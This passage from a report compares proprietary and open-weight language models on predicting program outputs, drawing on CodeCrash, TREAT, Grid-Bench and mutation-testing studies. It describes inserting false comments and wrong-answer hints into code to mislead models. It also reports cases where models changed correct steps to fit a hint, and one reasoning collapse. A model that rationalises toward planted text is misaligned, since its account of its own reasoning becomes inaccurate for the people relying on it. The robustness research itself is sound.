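On outputs, OpenAI's two models are well ahead, but the other proprietary models don't consistently beat the open-weight ones. DeepSeek-V3.2, which is open-weight, is close to Claude 4.5 and beats both Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7.

On CoRE's questions about intermediate values, with chain of thought, seven of the eight models score between 63% and 68%, and only Qwen-3 is far behind. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are practically level, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are 23.7 points apart on the October benchmark. The tasks also differ, since CoRE asks for one value at a time from a short function and the October benchmark asks for several values from a long run. CoRE's narrow range is a little suspicious, because models that differ by more than 50 points on the strict output measure would not normally score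 within five points of each other. Some of the questions may be ambiguous enough to lower every model's score.

### Are correct outputs built on wrong steps?

Gao and colleagues report that GPT-5, with direct prompting, predicted every output correctly for 84.6% of problems but got only 19% of the intermediate values right. They call this "superficial execution", meaning a model reaches the right output without reasoning correctly about the steps in between.

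That pair of numbers may have a simpler explanation. GPT-5 and o3 are reasoning models, yet with direct prompting they scored 19% and 10% on intermediate values, while the older Claude 3.7 scored 62%. Asking GPT-5 to work step by step raised its score on intermediate values by 46 points but its average output score by only about one point. It looks more like the model misread the question or gave its answer in the wrong form than like it couldn't follow the program. The same problem probably explains Claude 3 Haiku's 0.7% on LiveCodeBench.

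The chain-of-thought scores are better evidence. GPT-5 still showed a large gap, getting 96.8% of outputs right and 64.9% of intermediate values. This doesn't prove that the model reached correct outputs through wrong steps, because the researchers tested outputs and intermediate values in separate questions. A model that used a shortcut to get the output would not have needed the intermediate value.

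Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, directly checked the reasoning behind each answer. They gave five frontier and open-weight models tasks of 5 to 50 steps, such as tracking the position of objects or following a chain of pointers, but no ordinary programs. Most correct answers came with correct working, but 14.5% came from working that contained a mistake.

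### Is the robustness gap a matter of style?

CoRE's other main finding is that models often get one version of a program right and another wrong. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted the output correctly for 90.4% of versions on average but got every version right for only 64.8% of problems. For GPT-5 the figures were 96.8% and 87.9%.

The strict score is lower than the average because a single miss among four versions counts as a failure. A model with an independent 90.4% chance of passing each version would pass all four about 67% of the time, close to DeepSeek-V3.2's result. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives about 88%, almost exactly its score. The strict scores therefore mainly restate the averages in a harsher form, which widens the gap between the two models from 6 points to 23. They do show that a model's failures are scattered across versions rather than concentrated in a few impossible problems,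 but not whether a version's writing style or luck determined which one failed.

Gao and colleagues favour style as the explanation, and they have separate evidence for it. Models generally did best on code written by models from their own family and second best on code from OpenAI's models. OpenAI's models scored 98.2% on OpenAI's code. If models really do prefer their own family's style, the benchmark gives OpenAI's models a slight advantage, because they wrote 74 of the 255 solutions and Qwen's models wrote 21. A study that translated CRUXEval into other languages found no significant advantage of this kind, so the effect is not settled. OpenAI's code may also be easier to follow, which would explain why other families did well on it.

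The gap in strict scores narrowed when the models had to review and revise their answers twice. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 34.1% to 72.5% and Qwen-3's from 12.1% to 47.3%, while GPT-5's fell from 87.9% to 86.8%. Scores on intermediate values changed much less.

Every strict score in the results is a whole multiple of 1/91, which doesn't fit a benchmark of 60 problems, so it is unclear which items the percentages cover. The benchmark's source problems are public, and the researchers acknowledge that models may have seen them in training.

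### Long sequences with newer models

Most results for newer models come from tasks that resemble code but are not ordinary programs. *Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can work out the complete final grid from a starting grid of numbers, a set of rules and a list of up to 64 events. One rule, for example, pushes the numbers on a line together and adds up equal neighbours, once per event. Applied to 2, 2, 4, it gives 4, 4, 0, and then 8, 0, 0 when applied again. Each event acts on the grid left by the previous events, just as each pass of a loop in a program acts on the results of earlier passes.

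The table shows the share of grids that each model got entirely right, out of 192 per column. GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 are open-weight models.

| Model | After 1 event | After 16 events |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 45% |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 71% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 36% | 3% |
| GLM-5 | 50% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 77% | 9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 78% | 6% |

Kimi and MiniMax were slightly ahead of Claude after one event but more than 20 points behind it after 16. A test with only single events would not have shown Claude's lead. The proprietary GPT-5.4 Mini did worst of all, so whether a model is open-weight or proprietary doesn't explain how well it handles long sequences. The open-weight models here are older generations than the GLM-5.3 in the October code benchmark or the current Kimi K3.1 Pro, and newer ones could give different results.

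After 64 events, even GPT-5.6 Sol got only 13% of the grids fully right. It still got 82% of individual cells right, compared with 51% for copying the starting grid. Kimi and MiniMax did hardly better than copying. Claude returned a valid grid in only 58 of 192 attempts at this length, so part of its difficulty was producing an answer at all.

Small differences in reliability are enough to produce this pattern. Chapra and colleagues found that accuracy on their tasks fell geometrically with the number of steps, as it would if a model had the same chance of error at every step. Under that assumption, the gap between two models widens at first and then narrows. Two models that get 99% and 98% of steps right would be about 24 points apart after 50 steps. After 300 steps, both would finish correctly less than 5% of the time, and the gap would almost disappear, as it did on the NetworkX cases.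 The size of a gap therefore depends heavily on the number of steps that the test makers choose.

### Whole traces and real projects

Almost all models fail when asked for every step of a run instead of one or two checkpoints. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, gave 11 models programs in a small C-like language together with its formal rules. The best model got up to 90% of the final variable values right. When the models had to write out every step, only a handful scored above zero, and the best reached 35%.

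*CodeAlchemy* (Gupta, Prasad and Panda, 2026) includes a similar test, in which models had to reproduce every message a program logs as it runs, up to 300 lines. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 5.6% of the logs exactly right, compared with 1.4% for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b and 0.4% for Gemma 3 27B. This is poor evidence for a gap between frontier and open-weight models, because the researchers picked the programs on which gpt-oss-20b and Gemma had done worst in a trial run and did not use Claude in the selection. Giving gpt-oss-20b more reasoning lowered its score, because the reasoning often used up the space it needed for its answer.

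Bogomolov and Zharov (2026), in *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs*, showed 12 models tests from real Python projects, along with the project code each test runs, and asked whether each test would pass. They scored the models on F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a model predicts failures that don't happen or misses real ones. GPT-5.5 came first with 0.84. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b came second with 0.60, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.55), Claude Opus 4.7 (0.49) and OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 (0.38). Most models predicted that nearly every test would pass, and Claude Opus 4.7 identified only about a third of the real failures. The models also had to estimate how much memory each test would use. GPT-5.4 did best but was typically off by a factor of nearly four, compared with six for gpt-oss-120b and almost seven for Claude Opus 4.7.

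Code World Model, which did very well on CRUXEval after training on execution traces, scored 0.32 on the test failures and came last on most of the other measures. As with SWE-bench Verified, skill at short functions didn't carry over to large projects.

Training can still greatly improve step-by-step prediction when the test resembles the training data. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to act like a debugger, a tool for running code one step at a time. Given a program, its current variables and a command such as "step over this line", the model predicted the next state correctly more than 90% of the time.

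## Who loses more when code is renamed, padded or wrongly commented?

A new variable name, a block of code that never runs or a false comment should not change a model's answer, but with 2024 models it often did. In the largest test of this kind, proprietary and open-weight models both lost about 23% of their accuracy on average when they had to answer immediately. When they could reason step by step, the proprietary models lost about 10% and the open-weight models about 16%. Most 2025 reasoning models lost only a few percent, but false comments and wrong hints still misled some proprietary and some open-weight models.

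### How CodeCrash alters a program

In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on clean and altered versions of all 1,279 programs from CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench. The main task was to predict each program's output. They first gave every program the same layout, so that a model's losses wouldn't come from spacing or formatting, and they ran each altered program before using it.

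Some of Lam and colleagues' changes affect the program's structure. Renaming turns every variable into `Var_1`, `Var_2` and so on. Rewriting a condition replaces it with a roundabout one that has the same truth value. Dead code adds lines that never run or don't affect the result. They also apply all three together, which changes the function that adds up even numbers as follows.

```python
Var_1 = 24

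def f1(Var_1):
    def f2():
        while True:
            pass
    Var_2 = 0
    for Var_3 in Var_1:
        if (lambda: Var_3 % 2 == 0)():
            Var_2 += Var_3
        else:
            Var_2 += 0
        while Var_1 != Var_1:
            Var_4 = Var_1
    return Var_2
```

For `[5, 2, 8, 3]` it still returns 10. The 24 on the first line has no effect, because inside the function `Var_1` refers to the list. The loop in `f2` would never end, but nothing calls `f2`. The condition `Var_1 != Var_1` is always false.

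The other changes add misleading text. Lam and colleagues had GPT-4o write generic false remarks, picked usable ones by hand, and inserted them as comments next to assignments, loops, branches and return statements. For example, the comment beside `total = 0` might be that `total` never changes. Another variant puts the same remarks in print statements, which run but don't change what the function returns.

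The last change adds a hint, a comment that gives a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For this function, the hint might give the result as 18, the sum of all four numbers. A model can catch a false comment about a variable by reading the next few lines of code, but it can refute a hint only by working out the answer itself. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, also wrote the hints. This may have made the texts more or less misleading for GPT-4o than for the others.

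### Openness doesn't predict the drop

The paper's title and some of its figures changed between versions. The table uses a version that preceded the conference one, because the earlier version covers all the models in the same way. Newer models have since replaced all the models in the table. The drops are relative and are weighted averages over the four main changes, with a weight of one half on the combined structural change, one quarter on hints, and one eighth each on comments and print statements.

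| Model | Access | Clean, direct | Drop, direct | Clean, chain of thought | Drop, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Proprietary | 68.8% | 18.1% | 91.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Proprietary | 72.4% | 19.7% | 86.0% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Proprietary | 65.4% | 30.9% | 89.1% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open-weight | 67.8% | 20.8% | 89.5% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open-weight | 58.7% | 15.5% | 78.4% | 11.8% |
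| Llama 3.1 70B | Open-weight | 51.9% | 20.0% | 69.4% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open-weight | 35.5% | 22.9% | 44.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Open-weight | 58.1% | 23.2% | 82.8% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Open-weight | 42.6% | 37.9% | 58.2% | 19.5% |

With direct prompting, open-weight models had both the smallest drop in the table (Llama 3.1 405B) and the largest (Qwen2.5 7B). The seven proprietary models lost 23.2% on average, as did the ten open-weight models.

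Size predicts the drop better. In the Llama 3.1 series, the drop shrinks from 22.9% at 8 billion parameters to 15.5% at 405 billion, and in Qwen2.5 from 37.9% at 7 billion to 23.2% at 72 billion. GPT-4o lost less than GPT-4o mini, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet less than the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. Newer models also tend to lose less at the same size. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, lost 16.0%, compared with 20.0% for Llama 3.1 70B. The Gemini models are exceptions to both patterns, since Gemini 1.5 Flash lost less than the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash lost more than either.

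Model family matters as well. Llama 3.1 8B lost a smaller share of its score than Qwen2.5 32B, which is four times its size and lost 23.5%. But Llama 3.1 8B scored only 35.5% on clean code, so it had fewer points to lose, and Qwen2.5 32B was still well ahead of it on altered code. Gemini 2.0 Flash, by contrast, led Llama 3.1 405B by nearly 7 points on clean code but trailed it by about 4 on altered code.

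### Models differ in what misleads them

A model's average loss over several changes hides large differences between them. Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 36% to 40% of its accuracy with the combined structural change, false comments or print statements, but only 12.5% with hints. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost about 9% with false comments or print statements and 25.5% with hints.

The ranking therefore depends on the weights. Claude's drop was 19.7% in the earlier version of the paper and 16.3% in the conference version, according to Papernotes' *CodeCrash*, a third-party summary of the final paper. A plain average of the four changes reproduces the new figure, so the new weighting accounts for the difference. GPT-4o barely moved, from 18.1% to 18.4%, so it lost less than Claude in the earlier version and more in the conference version. The comparison between proprietary and open-weight models holds under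 either weighting, with averages within a point of each other.

Rewriting conditions lowered the 17 models' scores by 1.6 percentage points on average, and adding dead code lowered them by 6.5. Combining both changes with renaming lowered scores by 14.0 points.

Misleading hints in comments do more harm when the program is harder. In the final figures that Papernotes lists, they lowered accuracy by 12.4% on the short CRUXEval functions and by 33.0% on LiveCodeBench. Claude's accuracy fell by 43.4% on LiveCodeBench. This may be because a model forced to answer immediately can compute the result of a short function but not of a contest program, so the number in the comment is its best clue.

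### Written working helped the strongest models most

Chain of thought reduced the average drop from 23.2% to 13.8% in the final version. A gap between proprietary and open-weight models also appeared with chain of thought that had not appeared with direct prompting. In the earlier version's figures, the proprietary models lost 10.2% on average with chain of thought and the open-weight models lost 16.1%. Some of that gap comes from size, because three of the ten open-weight models have 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the other seven lost 13.4% on average.

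GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are a fairer comparison because their clean scores differ by only a point or two, with or without chain of thought. When they answered directly, their scores dropped by similar amounts, 18.1% for GPT-4o and 20.8% for DeepSeek-V3. With chain of thought, GPT-4o lost 4.2% and DeepSeek-V3 lost 12.1%. Most of DeepSeek-V3's loss came from comments and print statements, and it lost only 3.5% on hints.

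Chain of thought helped most against hints, cutting the average loss across all models from 19.7% to 6.2%, and least against print statements, where the loss fell from 23.6% to 19.6%. Print statements are executed, so a model that traces the program line by line copies the false message into its reasoning and may then rely on it. Gemini 1.5 Flash lost more on print statements with chain of thought (42%) than without it (32%).

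The written answers also show how models go wrong. In one case that Papernotes describes, Qwen2.5 72B evaluated a condition correctly, then reversed its conclusion after reading an incorrect comment that the branch never runs. In another, a model identified the right character in a string, then changed it in the next step to make the result match the hint. In their conference slides, Lam and colleagues call the first failure distractibility and the second rationalisation.

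Telling models to ignore comments helped much only when they could write out their reasoning, and not always then. On LiveCodeBench with false comments, the instruction raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 39.7% to 41.8% with direct prompting and from 70.2% to 82.1% with chain of thought, still 10 points below its score on clean code. GPT-4o's score with chain of thought rose from 87.5% to 89.4%, compared with 94.4% on clean code.

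False comments and print statements did not lower scores on input prediction, and they slightly raised direct scores. A comment that some branch never runs may steer a model towards a simple input that happens to work. The combined structural change still lowered scores by 27%, and the hints lowered them by 20%. A study that used only input prediction would have missed the harm from false comments.

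### Reasoning models and plausible wrong answers

Lam and colleagues also tested three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, but took only one answer per question. The table shows the LiveCodeBench results, with losses in percentage points and the average length of the models' reasoning in tokens.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Structure | Comments | Hints | Tokens, clean | Tokens, hints |
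|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0% | −0.6 | −12.3 | −19.6 | 240 | 330 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100% | −0.2 | −5.6 | −28.4 | 1,084 | 3,767 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8% | −1.3 | −2.7 | −0.6 | 906 | 2,597 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.0% | −0.2 | −4.6 | −1.0 | 1,518 | 3,713 |

Renaming, rewritten conditions and dead code together reduced the ordinary models' accuracy by a quarter but barely affected these reasoning models. Hints affected only the proprietary one, o3-mini. At high effort, it started from a perfect score, but when a hint was present it used more than three times as many tokens and still got over a quarter of the answers wrong. Its accuracy fell more at high effort than at low effort. Lam and colleagues interpret this as reasoning that amplifies a contradiction instead of resolving it. Alternatively, OpenAI's training may have made o3-mini more inclined to treat a comment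 as part of its instructions. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and with only one proprietary model, it can't show a difference between proprietary and open-weight reasoning models either.

QwQ-32B kept its accuracy, but on 4 of the 479 LiveCodeBench questions its reasoning ran out of control, exceeding 32,000 tokens. In the case shown in Lam and colleagues' slides, the model first reached the correct answer, −1, then came to a comment giving 12. It tried to justify 12, found that the code wouldn't produce it, and ran through the program again and again. The count of words such as "wait" and "perhaps" rose faster and faster, closely following a quadratic curve, and the last 12,000 tokens consisted only of "Hmm".

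Lam and colleagues call this reasoning collapse. Four cases from one model are too few to show how common it is, and a length limit would contain the cost. The doubling or tripling of ordinary token use matters more in practice, because it affected all three models and would raise costs for anyone who pays by the token.

### Newer models on the same changes

*TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later study from the same laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, tested newer models with these changes. It collected problems from the programming-practice websites GeeksforGeeks and HackerRank, masked the function names and asked for outputs. This team is different from the Gao and colleagues who made CoRE. The clean scores are all consistent with a test of 208 questions, so one question would be worth about half a point.

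The table shows the relative change in accuracy for the seven models that ran with reasoning on.

| Model | Access | Clean accuracy | Average change | Hints | Comments | Print statements | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Proprietary | 99.5% | 0.0% | −0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | +0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proprietary | 100% | −1.0% | −1.9% | −0.5% | −0.5% | −1.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open-weight | 98.1% | −2.8% | −5.9% | −2.5% | −1.5% | −1.5% |
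| Qwen3-32B | Open-weight | 98.6% | −4.0% | −3.4% | −4.9% | −3.4% | −4.4% |
| o4-mini | Proprietary | 99.0% | −5.6% | −6.8% | −13.6% | −1.5% | −0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Proprietary | 94.7% | −6.5% | −7.6% | −2.5% | −7.1% | −8.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | Open-weight | 97.6% | −12.3% | −8.4% | −27.6% | −10.8% | −2.5% |

The two most robust models are proprietary, but DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B rank ahead of o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Size doesn't explain the order, since the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 lost 27.6% of its accuracy to false comments and Qwen3-32B lost 4.9%. A difference that large within one family could come from the served version or its settings as easily as from the model itself.

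OpenAI's newer models seem to have overcome o3-mini's weakness. Hints lowered o4-mini's score by 6.8% and GPT-5's by half a percent. But these questions are different and probably easier, and GPT-5's result amounts to one or two wrong answers out of 208. That can't show how GPT-5 would do on a program it finds hard.

The nine models that answered directly lost much more, except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which lost 6.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 12.5%. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 lost 20.7% and 22.9%, about the same as Llama 3.3 70B (22.1%) and Llama 3.1 70B (22.9%). Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B lost between 26% and 31%. As a group, the open-weight models lost about 10 points more this time, but the two Claude models account for more than half of that gap.

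The two studies also report different losses for the same models. DeepSeek-V3 lost 21.1% in the final version of CodeCrash and 28.3% in TREAT, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 16.3% in CodeCrash and 12.5% in TREAT. The studies changed the code in nearly identical ways and differed only in the programs they used. A gap of a few points between two models in either study is therefore weak evidence that one is more robust.

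### Four ways to rename a variable

The effect of renaming depends on what the new names are. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) compared four renaming schemes on Python classes from the ClassEval benchmark and programs from LiveCodeBench. They kept only code with many branches, which left 37 items from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench, and ran each five times. The prompt told the models to reason step by step.

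- Numbered names replace each identifier with a label that keeps its role, such as `var1` or `method1`.
- Look-alike names are strings of nearly identical characters, which are hard to tell apart.
- Names from another field, such as `adrenaline_fd`, suggest a subject that has nothing to do with the program.
- Misleading names suggest the wrong behaviour, for example `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers up.

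GPT-4o is the only proprietary model in the comparison. The table gives pass@1 on LiveCodeBench.

| Model | Original | Numbered | Look-alike | Other field | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 75.5% | 68.7% | 72.1% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3% | 94.5% | 88.4% | 89.7% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 91.8% | 98.6% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2% | 65.3% | 56.4% | 63.9% | 75.5% |

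DeepSeek V3 lost the least, about 3 points on average over the four schemes, and Llama 4 Maverick lost the most, about 15. Both are open-weight. GPT-4o and Qwen3-Coder each lost about 8. The order nearly reversed on ClassEval. Llama 4 Maverick lost only 2 points on average there, and it scored slightly higher with numbered names than with the original ones. DeepSeek V3 lost almost 7, nearly all of it on look-alike names, which lowered its score from 90.0% to 69.3%. ClassEval has 37 items, so that drop is about eight programs, and the ClassEval order in particular could easily change with another sample.

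On LiveCodeBench, look-alike names did the most damage to all four models, and misleading names did fairly little. If models mainly inferred behaviour from names, one would expect the opposite, since a false name should be worse than a meaningless one. Look-alike names probably make it harder to keep several almost identical strings apart while copying them from step to step. A human reader who understood the code would struggle with that too.

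Names matter much more when the task is to describe a program. Le and colleagues had the models summarise the ClassEval classes, with GPT-4o grading the summaries. With the names removed, GPT-4o's own score fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, and the open-weight models' scores fell by 11 to 20 points. One summary of an obfuscated Minesweeper game, for example, described updates to a grid line by line. Scores for summaries of the LiveCodeBench programs hardly fell, since contest code mostly uses one-letter names already.

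### Do names unlock memorised answers?

Le and colleagues suspected that familiar names help a model retrieve an output from its training data. To test this, they had GPT-4o write new inputs that change the correct output, and counted how often a model still gave the old one. They left out programs with only a few possible outputs, such as true or false, because a model could give the old output by chance.

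On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o gave the old output 13 times with the original names, 5 times with look-alike names and twice with misleading ones. Llama 4 Maverick did so 9, 5 and 3 times, and DeepSeek V3 never did. Such cases were very rare on ClassEval. So at least GPT-4o, a proprietary model, and Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight one, had probably seen some of these test items, or copies of them, during training, and the original names made them more likely to repeat the memorised output.

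Memorisation doesn't explain most of the damage from renaming, though. DeepSeek V3 showed no sign of it on LiveCodeBench and still lost 7.5 points on look-alike names. Llama 4 Maverick lost almost 24 points there, or about 23 programs, while its count of old outputs fell by only four. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different inputs, but the difference is wide. Le and colleagues nevertheless sensibly recommend that a test of code execution change both the names and the inputs.

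### Gemma and Codestral

There is little evidence on Gemma. In the TREAT results, Gemma 3 27B scored 41.6% on a mixture of input and output prediction with clean code, level with Llama 3.1 70B. Gao, Li and colleagues did not test Gemma 3 27B on altered code.

The only usable result on altered code is for CodeGemma 7B, an older Google model built for code. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska tested it on their five meaning-preserving rewrites, changing one thing at a time.

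| Test | Original | Renamed | Mirrored comparison | Swapped if-else | `for` to `while` | Unrolled loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 33.2% | 38.0% | 31.7% | 28.4% | 26.3% | 10.9% |
| CRUXEval | 30.9% | 34.9% | 17.6% | 20.1% | 15.8% | 8.9% |

CodeGemma and most of the other open-weight models in the study did slightly better when a variable was renamed. Renaming lowered Gemini 3's score on LiveCodeBench by 32 points but barely changed GPT-5.2's. The gains may be partly because the researchers made up to two renamed versions of each program, which gave models up to two chances to get it right.

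Qwen2.5-Coder 7B is the natural comparison for CodeGemma because it is an open-weight code model of the same size. Across the five rewrites, CodeGemma lost an average of 18% of its original accuracy on LiveCodeBench and 37% on CRUXEval, while Qwen lost 19% and 40%. These losses are similar even though Qwen's scores on the original code were almost twice as high. Experts who read the models' explanations for their correct LiveCodeBench predictions judged that 45% of CodeGemma's rested on flawed reasoning, compared with 10% of Qwen's.

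No published test of this kind appears to give usable numbers for Codestral. The "Mistral" in Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's results is the company's general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, so it can't stand in for a code model. It is therefore unknown how much of its 37.9% score on LiveCodeBench Codestral would keep if the code were renamed or given a false comment.

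## What happens when the program's meaning or the language's rules change?

A model that repeats a remembered answer can still be right after a variable is renamed, but it will be wrong after an edit changes what the program returns. Models from 2023 and 2024 often made this mistake. After a one-symbol edit to common list functions, the open-weight DeepSeek-Coder 33B fell from 92% to 37% and the proprietary GPT-4o from 100% to 80%. The first reasoning models, open-weight and proprietary alike, lost less than 5 points. Tests that changed the language's rules were much harder. On short programs in which `+` meant subtraction, the open-weight reasoning model QwQ-32B scored as low as 7%, compared with 98% under ordinary rules. Of the eleven models in that test, only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost unaffected.

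### How one edit makes a new test item

Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, adapted mutation testing, a technique in which software engineers plant small bugs in a program to find out whether its tests catch them. An edit swaps one arithmetic, comparison or logical operator, exchanges a keyword such as `continue` for `break`, or changes one number. One of their programs copies part of a list:

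```python
def slice(lst, start, end):
    result = []
    for i in range(len(lst)):
        if i >= start and i < end:
            result.append(lst[i])
    return result
```

For the list `[10, 20, 30, 40, 50]` with `start` at 2 and `end` at 5, the function keeps positions 2, 3 and 4 and returns `[30, 40, 50]`. Yang and colleagues generated every version of a program that differed by one edit, ran them all on the same input, and discarded those that crashed or gave the same output as the original. They would discard the version that changes `<` to `<=`, because the list has no position 5 and the output stays the same. They would keep the version that changes `>=` to `>`, because it excludes position 2 and returns `[40, 50]`.

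From the remaining versions, they chose the one whose executed lines were most similar to the original's, breaking ties at random. This keeps the two programs about equally difficult. Otherwise, they might have picked an edit that makes the first condition always true, so that the function returns on its second line. If no edited version of a program remained, they dropped the original too.

They also counted how often a model gave the other version's answer, which they call reversion. For example, a model that reads the edited function and answers `[30, 40, 50]` has reverted, while one that answers `[50]` has made a different error. They excluded true-or-false outputs from this count because every wrong answer there matches the other version's.

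A model can also revert by accident. If it misreads `>` as `>=`, it will give the original program's answer without having memorised it. Such slips should be about as common in both directions, so Yang and colleagues also counted how often a model given the original program gave the edited program's answer. Only the excess of reversions over these opposite errors points to memory.

### Familiar, random and contest programs

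The researchers used three sets of programs. GPT-4o wrote 112 common list functions, such as sorting, searching and merging, which presumably appeared many times in all the models' training data. A random generator produced 100 list programs that nobody would normally write. One of them drops the first two elements of one list, puts the last element of another into a new list, and returns one of the two results depending on a number. Each of these programs came with three inputs. The third set contains solutions that people submitted to LeetCode contests.

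Ten models answered each question five times. Those without reasoning training got a worked example and an instruction to go step by step, so all ten could write out their reasoning. The table shows seven of the ten models. "Reverted" is how often a model gave the original function's answer when asked about the edited function.

| Model | Access | Familiar, original | Familiar, edited | Reverted | Random, original | Random, edited |
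|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | Open-weight | 91.7% | 37.3% | 54.0% | 45.8% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Open-weight | 99.6% | 73.4% | 26.1% | 85.7% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | Proprietary | 99.3% | 68.1% | 28.5% | 76.4% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | Proprietary | 100% | 80.1% | 16.0% | 91.3% | 93.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Open-weight | 100% | 95.7% | 3.0% | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open-weight | 100% | 98.2% | 0.6% | 97.7% | 98.9% |
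| o3-mini | Proprietary | 100% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 98.5% |

When familiar functions were edited, DeepSeek-Coder 33B gave the original function's answer more often than the correct one. It made the reverse error, giving the edited function's answer for the original, only 2.3% of the time, so accidental misreading can't explain much of this. The problem grew with function length. On functions of around 15 lines, the model's accuracy dropped by 80 points and it gave the original function's answer 77% of the time.

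The random programs serve as a control. Editing them lowered no model's score by more than a few points, so an edit doesn't in itself make a program harder to trace. DeepSeek-Coder got 92% of the familiar functions right but only 46% of the random programs, so its high score may partly reflect familiarity. Random programs may be harder in other ways, but the scores of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and GPT-4o fell far less from familiar functions to random programs.

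Yang and colleagues chose contest code from before and after the models' training cutoffs, the dates when their training data ends. They took 184 items from May to August 2023, before every model's cutoff, and 190 from August 2024 to January 2025, after every cutoff.

| Model | Before cutoff, original | Before cutoff, edited | After cutoff, original | After cutoff, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 46.8% | 24.0% | 34.5% | 25.5% |
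| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 80.4% | 68.0% | 75.8% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 83.2% | 69.3% | 75.4% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 91.2% | 77.9% | 89.4% | 79.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 97.9% | 95.8% | 98.6% | 95.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.3% | 95.8% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| o3-mini | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

All seven models without reasoning training scored 2 to 12 points lower on the newer original problems than on the older ones. Memory of the older solutions explains this better than greater difficulty does, because harder problems should also have lowered scores on the edited versions. Those scores hardly changed between the two periods, and they rose slightly for five of the seven models. Memory helped proprietary models too. GPT-4o mini lost 7.8 points on the newer originals, and the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder 32B lost 4.6.

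Even on new problems, which it can't have seen, GPT-4o scored almost 10 points lower on the edited programs than on the originals. Yang and colleagues suggest that people keep writing code in the same patterns, so a solution from after the cutoff can still look familiar. The evidence for this is weaker than for the list functions. GPT-4o reverted on 8.6% of the edited new programs, but it also made the opposite error on 3.7% of the originals. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder the figures were 12.4% and 10.2%, so habit explains little of its reversion.

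### Reasoning training mattered more than openness

The three reasoning models in the study were QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, both open-weight, and the proprietary o3-mini. On edited versions of familiar functions, they scored within about 4 points of each other, and the weakest of them beat GPT-4o, the best of the other seven models, by almost 16 points. Among the models without reasoning training, GPT-4o led the best open-weight model by about 7 points, which in turn led GPT-4o mini by 5.

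The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between two Alibaba models with the same number of parameters. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B specialises in code, and QwQ-32B has reasoning training. QwQ scored 22 points higher on edited familiar functions and 12 points higher on random programs. But it is also four months newer, and Yang and colleagues capped the Qwen2.5-Coder models' answers at 4,096 tokens while setting no limit for QwQ. They say longer answers only repeated themselves, so the cap probably had little effect on Qwen2.5-Coder's scores.

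Reasoning training didn't remove the models' preference for familiar code. In another experiment, the researchers showed each model both programs side by side, without mentioning that one was an edited copy, and asked it to pick the one it was more confident about and give its output. On the list functions, o3-mini picked the original 97% of the time and QwQ 99%, compared with 83% for DeepSeek-Coder 33B. On the random programs, every model picked the original about half the time. Reasoning training did make the models accurate on the less familiar version as well, and on the rare occasions when the reasoning models chose it, they were almost always right.

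Newer models have no room to improve on o3-mini's scores here. In the October 2026 benchmark of long program runs, too, switching reasoning on or off mattered more than the choice of model. But a one-symbol edit doesn't change the language, so a model that carefully applies the ordinary rules of Python will get the edited program right. When the language itself changes, a model can no longer rely on the ordinary rules of Python or C.

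### Changing what the operators mean

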